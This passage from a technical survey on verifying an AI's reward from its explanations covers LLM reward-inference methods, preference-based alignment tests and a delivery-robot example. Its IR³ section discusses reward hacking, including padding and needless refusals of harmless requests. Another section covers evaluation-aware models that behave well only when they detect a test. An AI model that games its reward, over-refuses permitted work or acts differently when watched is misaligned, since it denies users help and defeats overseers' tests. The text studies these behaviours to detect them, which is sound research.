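| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

The verbosity head clearly responds to verbosity. The complexity result rests on only 35 pairs, though even the low end of its confidence interval is 74%. The evidence for the other three labels is weaker. On the 200 pairs that targeted helpfulness, four heads with other labels agreed with the ratings 71% or 72% of the time, slightly more often than the helpfulness head did. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it means the test can't show that the head measures helpfulness in particular, since a head that combined helpfulness with some other quality could also pass.

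The audit also found a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores, although the heads' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular overall. It suggested that the overlap came from the frozen language model and not from the heads. But the angle between two weight vectors depends on the choice of features, so it can't show where the overlap comes from. The covariance of two heads' scores is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and it stays the same when A changes the features. For a verifier, the correlation is more useful than the angle because it shows that ordinary responses rarely separate the two labels.

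### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a model's objective from its behaviour and report how uncertain the inference is. They trained six small language models, the largest with about a billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a separate toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then gave their inference method pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one from the model before training and one from after.

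The inferred reward is linear, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal activations over the text o. The Boltzmann model gives the probability that the trained model's continuation has the higher reward. Bayesian inference then produces a distribution over θ, which the method approximates by treating the weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance. The output is therefore a signed weight with an error bar for each unnamed feature.

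Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and carried the distribution over from each round to the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. The log-determinant fell in every round for the largest model, which they present as direct evidence that the objective was becoming more identifiable. They suggest that an increase would indicate conflicting data.

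The formula for the variances undermines this reading. Let sᵢ² be the variance of weight i before a round and σᵢ² the variance after it. At the best fit,

1/σᵢ² = 1/sᵢ² + α²·Σ (Δφᵢ)²·E[p(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the pairs in the round, Δφᵢ is the difference in feature i, p is the probability the reward assigns to the observed choice, and α is a fixed constant. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no variance can grow. The log-determinant would also fall if someone had shuffled which continuation came from which model. Only an incomplete fit could make it rise.

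Treating the weights as independent also understates uncertainty when features occur together. In the self-driving car example, the data always shows pedestrians with dogs. Suppose each weight starts with variance 1, and the data measures the sum of the two with variance 1/99. The data doesn't show how the sum divides between them, so the exact variance of each weight falls only to 0.50, but the independent approximation gives 0.01. A verifier would take the weight on dogs to be accurate to about ±0.1 when its standard deviation is about 0.7, so the reported sign could easily be wrong.

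The method also flags text that is unlike its training data. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the model, because the variance of the reward, Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², grows as the standardised features move away from their average of zero. The flag may still be useful, but the correlation is weak evidence that the inferred objective is right.

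The most informative test was to train the original language model again on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments. With rewards from the second round on, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

None of these tests compares θ with a true weight vector, and none could, because the toxicity classifier doesn't use these features. The other measures test prediction by checking whether the reward picks the right continuation from a pair or separates toxic from harmless text. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features is restrictive and that weak features would make identification harder.

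### IR³

Beigi and colleagues also compare a language model before and after training, but they reconstruct the reward with a neural network and then break it into parts. They aim to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, for example by padding its answers.

The network receives one response from the trained model and four from the earlier version, all to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's response. The optimal way to do this is to compare the factor by which training changed each response's probability. This factor is π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), and Z(x) is the same for all five responses. The network can therefore learn the reward without computing Z(x), which would require summing over every possible response.

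Beigi and colleagues tested this with five existing reward models, so they could compare the reconstructed scores with the true ones. They also trained a new language model on each reconstruction and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model trained on the true reward. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each model's answers equally often.

| True reward model | Rank correlation of scores | Agreement on pairs | Win rate of the retrained model |
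|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the correlation is 0.89 or higher in every case, but this is true of only one of the five. ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, was the hardest to reconstruct.

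In a comparison of methods by Beigi and colleagues, the retrained model recovered about 94% of the gain in true reward. They also report a low divergence of 0.024 between its responses and those of the original trained model. But the model before any training had a divergence of only 0.046, so by this measure retraining closed about half of the gap, which shows that two language models can earn nearly the same reward and still write noticeably different responses.

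These experiments come closer to testing identification than the Alignment Auditor's do, because they check the reconstruction against known scores. But they check it only on the test responses, and disagreement on one pair in seven could easily hide a rare but serious flaw.

The explanation itself is a "scorecard". Let h be the list of numbers in the reconstructed network just before its linear last step, and w the weights of that step. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active parts, approximates h as a sum Σ fᵢdᵢ plus a constant, where only a few of the fᵢ are non-zero for any one response. The reward is then approximately

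Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c, with ωᵢ = w·dᵢ.

Each feature has one fixed weight ωᵢ, and GPT-4o names the feature after reading the text that activates it most.

This removes some of the ambiguity in learned features. If h becomes Ah and every dᵢ becomes Adᵢ, the weights ωᵢ stay the same. But training the autoencoder selects the dᵢ that minimize squared error in h, and A changes that error. Two networks that compute the same reward can therefore have different features and different scorecards. Beigi and colleagues repeated their reconstructions with three random seeds and reported how much the correlations varied, but they did not report whether each seed produced the same features.

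The method used responses already known to exploit the reward to find features linked to hacking. It flagged features that raised the reward on these responses and whose average contribution there was at least two standard deviations above normal. In one case, 22 flagged features related to padding, such as restating a point or adding caveats. In another, 19 related to excessive caution. Ranking responses by the flagged features' combined contribution placed a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for the original score or simple rules.

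Training against the flagged features also helped, and in the most successful version refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%. This is good evidence that the features help detect and reduce known kinds of hacking. It doesn't establish that they are the parts of the original reward, because a different set of features that rises and falls with padding would pass the same tests. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples, so it is less suited to finding flaws nobody has thought of.

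### RewardExplainer

He et al. explain an existing reward model in plain English. They give a language model, the explainer, a prompt and two responses, and tell it which response the reward model scored higher. The explainer then writes short statements of what the reward model may have favoured, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

The explainer first learned from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposed statements for another 4,000 pairs, and a second language model tested the statements by editing the responses. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's reward, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's reward. Further training taught the explainer to prefer statements that passed both tests.

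The table gives the range of results for three reward models. GPT-4o wrote its own statements without the extra training, and the Contrastive Explanations method chose from a fixed list of attributes.

| Method | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both | Statement matches the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% | 72–74% |
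| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% | 82–92% |

RewardExplainer did best throughout, but more than half of its statements failed at least one of the two edits. An edit counted as a success if it moved the reward in the right direction by any amount. In one example, adding an invitation for the user to say which kind of wave they meant raised the reward of one response by 2.47, while deleting such an invitation from the other lowered its reward by only 0.31. An edit that moved the reward at random would succeed about half the time in each direction. He and colleagues used random edits as a control when they graded the quality of the rewriting, but not when they measured these success rates.

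The edits can also change more than they are meant to. *RATE*, an earlier method for measuring what reward models respond to, assumes that all such rewrites are imperfect, so it rewrites each response twice. Both versions in a comparison then contain the unintended changes the rewriter tends to make. RewardExplainer compares an edited response with the original, and has the rewriter change as little else as possible.

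The test in the last column of the table is weaker than a test of prediction. A language model reads one statement and picks the response that fits it better, and the answer counts as correct if the reward model scored that response higher. The explainer already had access to the correct answer, so a statement such as "uses more commas" could score perfectly if the higher-scoring response had more commas, even if commas had no effect on the reward model's score.

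The edits are therefore the only direct test of what the reward model responds to, and they can identify only the direction of an effect. He et al. combined the statements for one reward model into 15 general tendencies. According to this list, the model gives higher rewards to answers with minimal digression and also to answers that add background beyond the question. Both may be true, but the list doesn't include effect sizes, so a verifier can't tell which tendency has the larger effect when they conflict. As with rankings of features, rewards with very different trade-offs fit the same list.

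The statements helped improve the reward models. He and colleagues turned them into training examples in which the worse answer had a suspicious feature, such as needless padding. On a benchmark of reward hacking, one reward model improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. It reached 76.2% when trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead, so about 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the suspected flaws. The strongest of the three reward models improved by only one point in total.

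### When a model can recognise a test

The Alignment Auditor and IR³ both rely on samples of a language model's behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if the model can detect when it is being evaluated, such evidence has a limit that more testing of the same kind can't remove.

In this argument, an alignment hypothesis θ specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction. The model's policy, π_θ(a|h, z), gives the probability of an action a given a conversation h and information z. The model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on z and z is correlated with the test. For example, z could reflect the style of the prompts or the structure of the conversation. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test if they give the same probability to every set of results the test could produce.

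Suppose one model always refuses to help someone fabricate evidence, while another refuses if z indicates a test and helps otherwise. If z indicates a test in every evaluation, both models produce the same results. More prompts don't distinguish them, because each new prompt is also part of a test. Good results therefore show only that a model behaves well when z indicates a test. In the terms used for explanation formats, test results are not enough for the verdict "safe in ordinary use", because two models with the same results can differ in whether they are safe.

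The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the possible policies include ones that behave differently depending on z, that the evaluation is finite, and that the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro presents a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-3B that complied when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when equivalent prompts lacked that signal.

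Santos-Grueiro counts any correlation between z and the test as evaluation awareness. But two models are exactly indistinguishable only if z is reliable during testing. If the second model mistook 10% of tests for ordinary use and misbehaved each time, it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent tests. Evaluators can therefore gain a lot by making tests harder to recognise, even if some models still recognise a few.

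The same test results could come from a model that intends no deception but has learned habits that fit the style of common tests and fail elsewhere. The argument limits what good behaviour can prove, but it doesn't show that such models are common or that testing is pointless, since a test can still reveal bad behaviour when it occurs.

The limit also applies to objectives inferred from that behaviour. If a language model behaves differently during an audit, the Alignment Auditor and IR³ will reconstruct a reward that fits its behaviour in the audit, and that reward may pass every check on held-out samples from the same audit. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence from inside the model.

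## Testing whether every remaining reward is acceptable

As the first section explained, a verifier can judge a robot without knowing its exact reward if every consistent reward gives the same verdict. Let A be the set of acceptable rewards and C(e) the consistent set of an explanation e. The explanation shows that the robot is acceptable if

C(e) ⊆ A.

If C(e) and A share no rewards, the explanation shows that the robot is unacceptable. If A contains only some of the rewards in C(e), the verifier can't decide. Identifying the exact reward is therefore sufficient for a verdict but not necessary.

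### The aligned reward set

To use this criterion, the verifier needs a description of A. In symbols, the aligned reward set of Brown and colleagues for a human with weights w* is

A(w*) = {w : OPT(w) ⊆ OPT(w*)},

where OPT(w) is the set of optimal policies under w. The inclusion runs in one direction, so the robot needn't be willing to follow every policy the human would accept.

A robot can behave well once even if its reward is outside this set. Suppose its weights are 5 for the parcel, −1 per minute, −4 per person startled and 0 for battery charge. The five-minute courtyard route is then worth 5 − 5 = 0, the same as staying in the dock, so the robot could take the courtyard route today and stay in the dock tomorrow.

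Brown and colleagues exclude such ties by using strict inequalities. For a state s and an action a, let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes a and then follows a policy that is optimal for the human. For every state, every action a that the human considers optimal and every action b that the human does not, they write down the row

Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b).

They collect these rows in a matrix Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive. The weights that pass form a region with flat sides, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

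The proof that passing guarantees alignment has two steps. If w′ passes, then no single departure from the human's policy improves the return under w′, so that policy is optimal for the robot as well. The numbers in Δw′ are then differences between the best returns the robot can get after each action. Since they are all positive, every action the human rejects is strictly worse for the robot than one the human accepts, and no optimal policy for the robot ever uses it. ∎

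The verifier computes Δ once and can use it for any robot, without working out each robot's optimal policy. Many rows of Δ are usually redundant because the others imply them, and a linear program can find and remove the redundant ones.

An aligned robot can fail the test if the human is indifferent between some options. Suppose the human likes the east and west gates equally and prefers both to the dock, while the robot ranks the east gate first, the dock second and the west gate last. The robot will always use the east gate, which the human accepts. But it fails the test because Δ also has a row that compares the west gate with the dock.

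### A three-question test for the delivery robot

Suppose the human has three requirements for the delivery robot, each about a choice between two options. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ be the weights of the parcel, each minute, each startled person and battery charge. We ignore any feature that a requirement doesn't mention.

| The robot should | Condition | Value for (6, −1, −4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel when it takes two minutes | w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 | 4 |
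| Wait three minutes rather than startle one person | 3w₂ − w₃ > 0 | 1 |
| Give up a delivery that startles two people | −w₁ − 2w₃ > 0 | 2 |

The matrix Δ has the rows (1, 2, 0, 0), (0, 3, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, −2, 0), and the delivery robot passes. The human strictly prefers one option in each choice, so here the polytope is exactly the aligned reward set. The rows are linearly independent, so every combination of answers is possible and no question is redundant.

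Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the three values by c, which does not change the result. A format that determines the weights up to a positive scale factor is therefore as good for this purpose as one that gives them exactly.

The other formats leave more rewards to check. For comparison, the table includes the robot that would startle up to 19 people to make a delivery, from the section on rankings. Its weights are (6, −0.1, −0.3, 0.2), and it fails the test because its value for giving up the delivery is −6 + 0.6 = −5.4.

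| What the verifier knows | Delivery robot | Careless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights up to positive scaling | Accept | Reject |
| Absolute attributions | Undecided: 4 of 16 rewards pass | Reject: none of 16 passes |
| Weights up to the global sign | Undecided: 1 of 2 passes | Reject: neither passes |
| Signs and ranking by size | Undecided | Undecided |
| Top-two summary | Undecided: passes if w₂ > −4/3 | Reject: none passes |

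The absolute attributions are 6 for the parcel, 1 for each minute, 4 for the startle and 2 for the battery. Two minutes can shift the total by at most 2, so the two-minute delivery is worthwhile only if the parcel weight is +6. Given that weight, the robot gives up the other delivery only if the startle weight is −4. The signs of the minute and battery weights then make no difference, so four rewards pass.

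The same format is enough to reject the careless robot, even though the verifier can't tell whether its parcel weight is +6 or −6. If the weight is +6, startling two people reduces the robot's reward by at most 0.6, so it won't give up the delivery to avoid startling them. If the weight is −6, it won't make the two-minute delivery.

The signs and the ranking can't separate the two robots, because both robots have the same signs and the same ranking.

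For the top-two summary, "parcel +6, startled −4", the verifier can compute each condition's lowest possible value. The minute weight, w₂, lies between −4 and 4, so the lowest values are −2 for the two-minute delivery, −8 for waiting and 2 for giving up the delivery. Only the last condition is certain to hold. The robot passes the whole test if w₂ > −4/3, which is true in two thirds of the box of consistent rewards. The actual weight of −1 qualifies, but the verifier can't tell that from the summary. If the summary also listed the battery weight, the minute weight could still be anywhere between −2 and 2, which isn't enough to guarantee a pass. For any consistent set described by linear inequalities, the verifier can do the same check with one linear program for each row of Δ.

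A test can pass unacceptable rewards if its questions don't check the relevant preference. Two of the four passing rewards in the table give the robot +1 per minute, so it would prefer a slow delivery to a fast one. If the human adds a question asking whether the robot prefers a two-minute delivery to a three-minute one, the condition −w₂ > 0 removes both of these rewards. The two remaining rewards differ only in the sign of the battery weight.

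### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues work out how many questions a verifier needs, depending on what the robot can report. They assume the robot maximises a reward that is linear in features it shares with the human. Let d be the number of features and b the largest number of states that can follow any action.

| What the robot reports | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
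| Its reward in a chosen state | At most d |
| The best return it can get from a chosen state or action | At most d(b + 1) |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Logarithmic, for random pairs |

Rewards in d states with linearly independent features give d equations for the d weights. If the robot reports only best returns, the verifier can compute its reward in a state from

R(s) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)],

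where Q(s, a) is the best return after taking action a in state s and V(s′) is the best return from the next state. This takes one question about Q and up to b questions about V for each state. With four features and three possible next states, the total is at most 16.

In all of these cases, the verifier first recovers the weights and then checks them against Δ. With preferences, the verifier can reach a verdict without learning the weights. The delivery robot needs to answer only three questions, one for each row, and infinitely many weight vectors that aren't multiples of each other give the right answers.

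The logarithmic figure for random pairs relies on the halving rule, which the section on rankings showed is too optimistic. Choosing the pairs to match the rows of Δ avoids this problem.

### Why actions alone can't verify exactly

If the verifier can only watch a robot's actions, exact verification is impossible in a finite number of observations. Brown and colleagues prove this using a robot that acts at random, which may happen to choose correctly every time. For example, a robot that takes the corridor 1% of the time has a 37% chance of choosing the courtyard 100 times in a row. The chance falls to 5% after about 300 observations, but it never reaches zero.

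Knowing the action probabilities would solve this in a finite environment, because the verifier could check that the robot gives every bad action zero probability in every state. Knowing that the robot is rational helps less. The robot in the earlier example that values the courtyard and the dock equally is rational, and it could take the courtyard whenever someone is watching.

Brown and colleagues therefore tried three approximate tests that check what the robot would do in selected states. The first uses critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action. The second uses every state along a small set of informative trajectories chosen by an algorithm designed for teaching. The third uses the states that produced the non-redundant rows of Δ. All three pass every aligned robot, but they may also pass some misaligned ones.

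### How the tests performed

One test environment was a grid with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for ordinary squares and −50 for water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot there. One tested whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to continuing across ordinary squares, and the other whether it preferred crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

Brown and colleagues then measured how often each test detected misaligned robots in randomly generated grids. Asking for weights or preferences detected all of them, as the theory predicts. The teaching method detected nearly all of them but needed more questions. Asking about the states behind Δ took few questions but missed more misaligned robots. The critical-state test needed the most questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the number of reward features stayed the same.

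Testing is harder when the human can't write down their reward. For a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected preferences between pairs of trajectories and turned them into a test. They removed duplicate and redundant questions, along with those where the estimated difference in return was below a threshold ε. The threshold allows for robots that are only slightly worse than optimal.

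With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six questions drawn from 100 preferences. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 preferences. It was measured against a longer test, in which a reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. The result shows that six questions can give the same answer as a much longer test, but it doesn't show that they predict safe driving.

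A pilot study with real preferences reached 72% accuracy at the best threshold, on a set of rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers supplied the preferences. They also decided which rewards were aligned by judging whether one optimal trajectory for each seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because a reward can produce one sensible trajectory and still fail in states that the trajectory never reaches.

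The experiments also showed that adding questions can make a test worse. When Brown and colleagues generated extra questions at random, almost no reward passed. Many of the questions compared two bad trajectories, which an aligned robot needn't rank as the human does. For example, the robot from the first section with a startle weight of −10 would fail a question comparing the corridor with the dock, even though it takes the courtyard.

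### Whether the verdict holds in a new environment

The rows of Δ describe the choices available in one environment. If the only options are the courtyard, the corridor and the dock, the careless robot passes the test, but this does not show what the robot will do if someone locks the courtyard.

If only the options change, and the features and weights stay the same, we can determine exactly which new choices passing the test guarantees. Let x be the required option's feature totals minus the alternative's. By Farkas' lemma, every reward that passes the test also leads to the required choice if and only if x is a non-zero sum of the rows of Δ, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

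For example, the three-question test also shows that the robot would wait two minutes rather than startle one person, because

(0, 2, −1, 0) = ¼(1, 2, 0, 0) + ½(0, 3, −1, 0) + ¼(−1, 0, −2, 0).

Passing all three questions doesn't show that the robot would make a one-minute delivery. A robot with weights (−1.5, 1, −4, 0) passes them because its reward increases with the time it spends, but a one-minute delivery gives it a reward of −0.5. Adding the question about fast and slow deliveries settles this case too.

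Transfer can fail more badly if the reward for an action depends on what happens next. Suppose the robot enters a corridor that is empty 90% of the time in the original building and 50% of the time in a new one. The verifier knows only that entering the corridor has an expected reward of 1 in the original building.

| Reward if empty | Reward if crowded | Expected reward, original building | Expected reward, new building |
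|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any two environments and any target values for the expected reward in the new one, some reward has the same expected rewards as the true reward in the original environment and matches the targets for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Such a reward exists because two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the two equations for the expected rewards always have a common solution. The result covers any explanation computable from best returns in the original environment, including the robot's optimal behaviour there.

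The theorem applies however small the change in probabilities is, but small changes require extreme rewards. If the corridor were empty 89% of the time instead of 90%, the two rewards would have to differ by 400 for the expected reward to fall from 1 to −3. A verifier who knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10 can be sure that this change in probabilities shifts the expected reward by at most 0.2.

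Skalse and colleagues also note that the result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state, as in R(s) = w·φ(s), this kind of ambiguity disappears and the best returns determine the reward. Behaviour alone may still not rule out some potential shaping.

Data from more than one environment can also help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies rewards learned from experts who share a reward but act in different environments. If two experts' policies are known exactly, an earlier condition on the environments guarantees that the learned reward is correct up to a constant, and therefore transfers to any transition probabilities. The same condition isn't enough to guarantee this with a finite number of demonstrations.

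Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two training environments, each with its own expert. Both experts want to be in the same state. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and only a slight effect in the other, so the reversed reward −r explains both experts almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, an agent trained on −r tries to leave the state that the experts want to stay in. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities if the two training environments are different enough and the experts are close enough to optimal under that reward. With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in the transition probabilities.

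### Two environments that test all the others

Brown and colleagues prove that a verifier who can design the test environments needs only two to check a robot for every environment with the same states and human reward. This seems to contradict the pessimism above.

The test first rescales the human's reward so that the best state has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose the human gives a state a value of 0.6 and allows an error of 0.05. In one environment, α is 0.55 for that state and the robot should stay. In the other, α is 0.65 and the robot should gamble. If it does both, its own rescaled value for the state must be between 0.55 and 0.65.

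The same two environments test every other state at once, with a separate α for each state. If the robot's rescaled reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the human's in every state, the human loses at most ε of return from the robot's behaviour in any environment. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.05 in every state therefore limits the loss to 1, when the highest possible return is 10.

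There is no contradiction with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because the reward here depends only on the state and the verifier controls the transition probabilities. But the assumptions are strong:

- Each of the two queries returns the robot's entire policy, so a test with 1,000 states involves nearly 2,000 answers.
- The verifier must be able to send the robot from any state to the best or worst one with an exact probability. This may be possible in a simulation, but hardly in a building.
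- The permitted error shrinks as γ approaches 1, so the verifier needs an upper limit on γ in advance. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires an error of at most 0.005.
- The proof divides by the range of the robot's reward and therefore excludes constant rewards. A robot with a constant reward doesn't care whether it stays or gambles, so it could pass both tests and then do anything.

The robot must also act in the tests as it would elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't establish this for a model that may detect that it is being evaluated.

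### Choosing for the worst case

If the remaining rewards don't all give the same verdict, someone may still have to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst outcome over the consistent set is least bad. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, they choose

x that minimises max L(r, x) over all r in the consistent set.

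They call the remaining loss the uninformativeness of the data. It measures how much loss the ambiguity could cause, whereas Skalse and colleagues' criterion tests only whether all the rewards lead to the same choice.

Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions. One possible reward gives them the values 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 1 − D, 1 and 0, where D is small. The two rewards have different best actions, so they fail the criterion of identical outcomes, but taking the first action loses at most D. The best mixture of the first two actions takes the first with probability 1/(1 + D) and loses at most D/(1 + D). For D = 0.1, it takes the first action 91% of the time and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly say that an equal mixture of the two also improves on taking the first action, but it loses ½ under the first reward.

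The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return under the rewards consistent with the feedback, and reports the midpoint. In a small road simulation, six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate was therefore 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary consistent reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. The worst-case error was larger than the estimate, so the range included zero and the feedback didn't show which policy was better.

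Lazzati and Metelli write about an unknown human reward, but the calculation also works when the unknown reward is the robot's. Given the delivery robot's top-two summary, the difference between the courtyard and the corridor can be anything from −4.4 to 12.4. The midpoint, 4, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is 8.4. The common shortcut of setting the omitted weights to zero also gives 4 here.

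The reward with the smallest worst-case distance from the remaining candidates may not be a candidate itself. If the verifier has narrowed the candidates to w and −w, that reward is zero, under which every policy is optimal. For deciding whether to use the robot, measuring the loss in behaviour is more helpful than measuring the distance between rewards.

Suppose the human's weights are (6, −1, −4, 2), and the robot can also roam the corridor for ten minutes and startle 20 people, an option worth −90 to the human. Under every reward consistent with the top-two summary, the robot either takes the courtyard or stays in the dock, so the human loses at most 2.4, the courtyard's return. Leaving the robot off always loses that 2.4, so switching it on is never worse. If the human knows only that the robot's weights are w or −w, the robot might roam the corridor, and the worst loss is 92.4, which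 makes the robot unsafe to use.

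## Combining formats to remove the remaining ambiguity

A verifier who can't reach a verdict from one explanation can ask for another in a different format. If the two outputs are e₁ and e₂, the rewards that remain possible are those in both consistent sets,

C(e₁) ∩ C(e₂).

The delivery robot's absolute attributions (parcel 6, minute 1, startled 4, battery 2) are consistent with 16 rewards, and its ranking by signed weight (parcel, battery, minute, startled) is consistent with infinitely many. Only two rewards fit both, because together they determine every sign except that of the smallest weight (here, minute), as the two rankings did earlier. The robot passes the three-question test from the previous section whichever sign the minute weight has, but neither format alone would have been enough to show this.

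### When a second format helps

Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either one alone. The same proof works for explanation formats. Two formats used together separate any two rewards that either format separates. If neither format's output determines the other's, each format fails to separate some rewards that the other separates, so using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

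The converse also holds. Absolute attributions determine the ranking by size, so a verifier who has the attributions learns nothing from that ranking.

The theorem guarantees an improvement for some rewards, but the reward of the robot under test may not be one of them. For example, if all of a robot's weights are zero, its absolute attributions already show this, so a second format can't add anything.

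### Three pairings for the delivery robot

Absolute attributions omit signs, but the answer to a question such as "does delivering a parcel raise your reward?" provides one. Identifying all four signs takes four yes-or-no questions, because there are 16 possible rewards and three answers can distinguish only eight. Determining the verdict takes only two questions, one about the sign of the parcel weight and one about the sign of the startle weight, because the other two signs don't affect it.

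A signed number can rule out more possibilities than a yes or no, as the signed reward of a test state did earlier. For a delivery that takes one minute, startles one person and ends with a full charge, a total of 3 determines all four signs, while a total of 1 would have left two possible combinations of signs.

A ranking by size with known signs does not determine the trade-offs. An exchange rate, such as "one parcel offsets 1.5 startled people", fixes the ratio of two weights. Three rates that link all four features determine the weights up to positive scaling, but two are enough for the verdict. The rate of 1.5 shows that the robot would give up a delivery that startles two people. If the second rate equates one startled person with four minutes, the robot would wait three minutes to avoid startling someone. A parcel then offsets six minutes, so a two-minute delivery is worthwhile. The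 first rate alone is enough to fail the careless robot, which treats one parcel as offsetting 20 startled people.

A robot that can answer only yes or no must be asked several questions about each rate. If the rate is between 1 and 20, it takes six questions, each halving the range, to narrow it to less than half a person.

A sparse summary needs a limit on T, the sum of the absolute values of the omitted weights. If two options differ by at most D in each omitted feature, those features can shift the comparison by at most T·D. For the robot that photographs 100 rooms, T is 10, so the photographs can add or subtract at most 10, whereas the top-two summary alone allows up to 400. If T were 5, the verifier could be sure that no set of photographs outweighs a parcel.

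The same number helps with the delivery robot, but only if the summary lists one more weight. Given the top-two summary and a total of 3, the minute weight could still be −3, and the robot passes only if that weight is above −4/3. Given the top-three summary and a total of 1, the minute weight is at least −1, so the robot passes.

| What the verifier has | What is open | What to ask for | Answers needed for the verdict | Answers needed for the weights, up to positive scaling |
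|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute attributions | Four signs | Signs | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute values for four features and three complete deliveries | Global sign | A signed comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Signs and ranking by size | Trade-offs | Exchange rates | 2 | 3 |
| Top-two summary | Minute and battery weights | Those weights | 1 | 2 |
| Top-three summary | Minute weight | Total of omitted weights, then the sign | 1 | 2 |

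A list of four signed weights would make all these questions unnecessary. Combining formats is worthwhile when the tool can't produce such a list or the list would be too long to read.

### Four kinds of feedback

The same reasoning applies to the feedback from which a robot learns its reward. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They treat each as a preference for one trajectory over another. For a stop, the preferred trajectory is the one in which the robot stays where the person halted it. Each piece of feedback therefore confines the weights to one or more half-spaces. They measure the remaining ambiguity as the volume of the weights in the unit ball that are consistent with the feedback.

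With unlimited, error-free feedback in one environment, comparisons can rank all trajectories. Demonstrations show that the best trajectory from a starting state beats the others from that state, but not how the others compare. Corrections compare only trajectories with the same starting state. A stop compares two endings of one trajectory, so it involves only the features along that trajectory.

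Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than any of the other three kinds of feedback. The set can't be larger, because the other kinds are special cases of comparisons. The proof that it is strictly smaller relies on an assumption in the appendix that the other feedback leaves at least one comparison unimplied. This assumption fails if, for example, every delivery starts from the dock, because corrections can then compare any two routes and leave the same set as comparisons do.

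So once a verifier has every comparison in an environment, the other three kinds of feedback add nothing, except that they can help when outcomes depend on chance. A demonstration can then show whether a gamble is worth taking, which even a perfect ranking of outcomes doesn't show. The main reason to mix kinds of feedback within one environment is therefore that data is limited.

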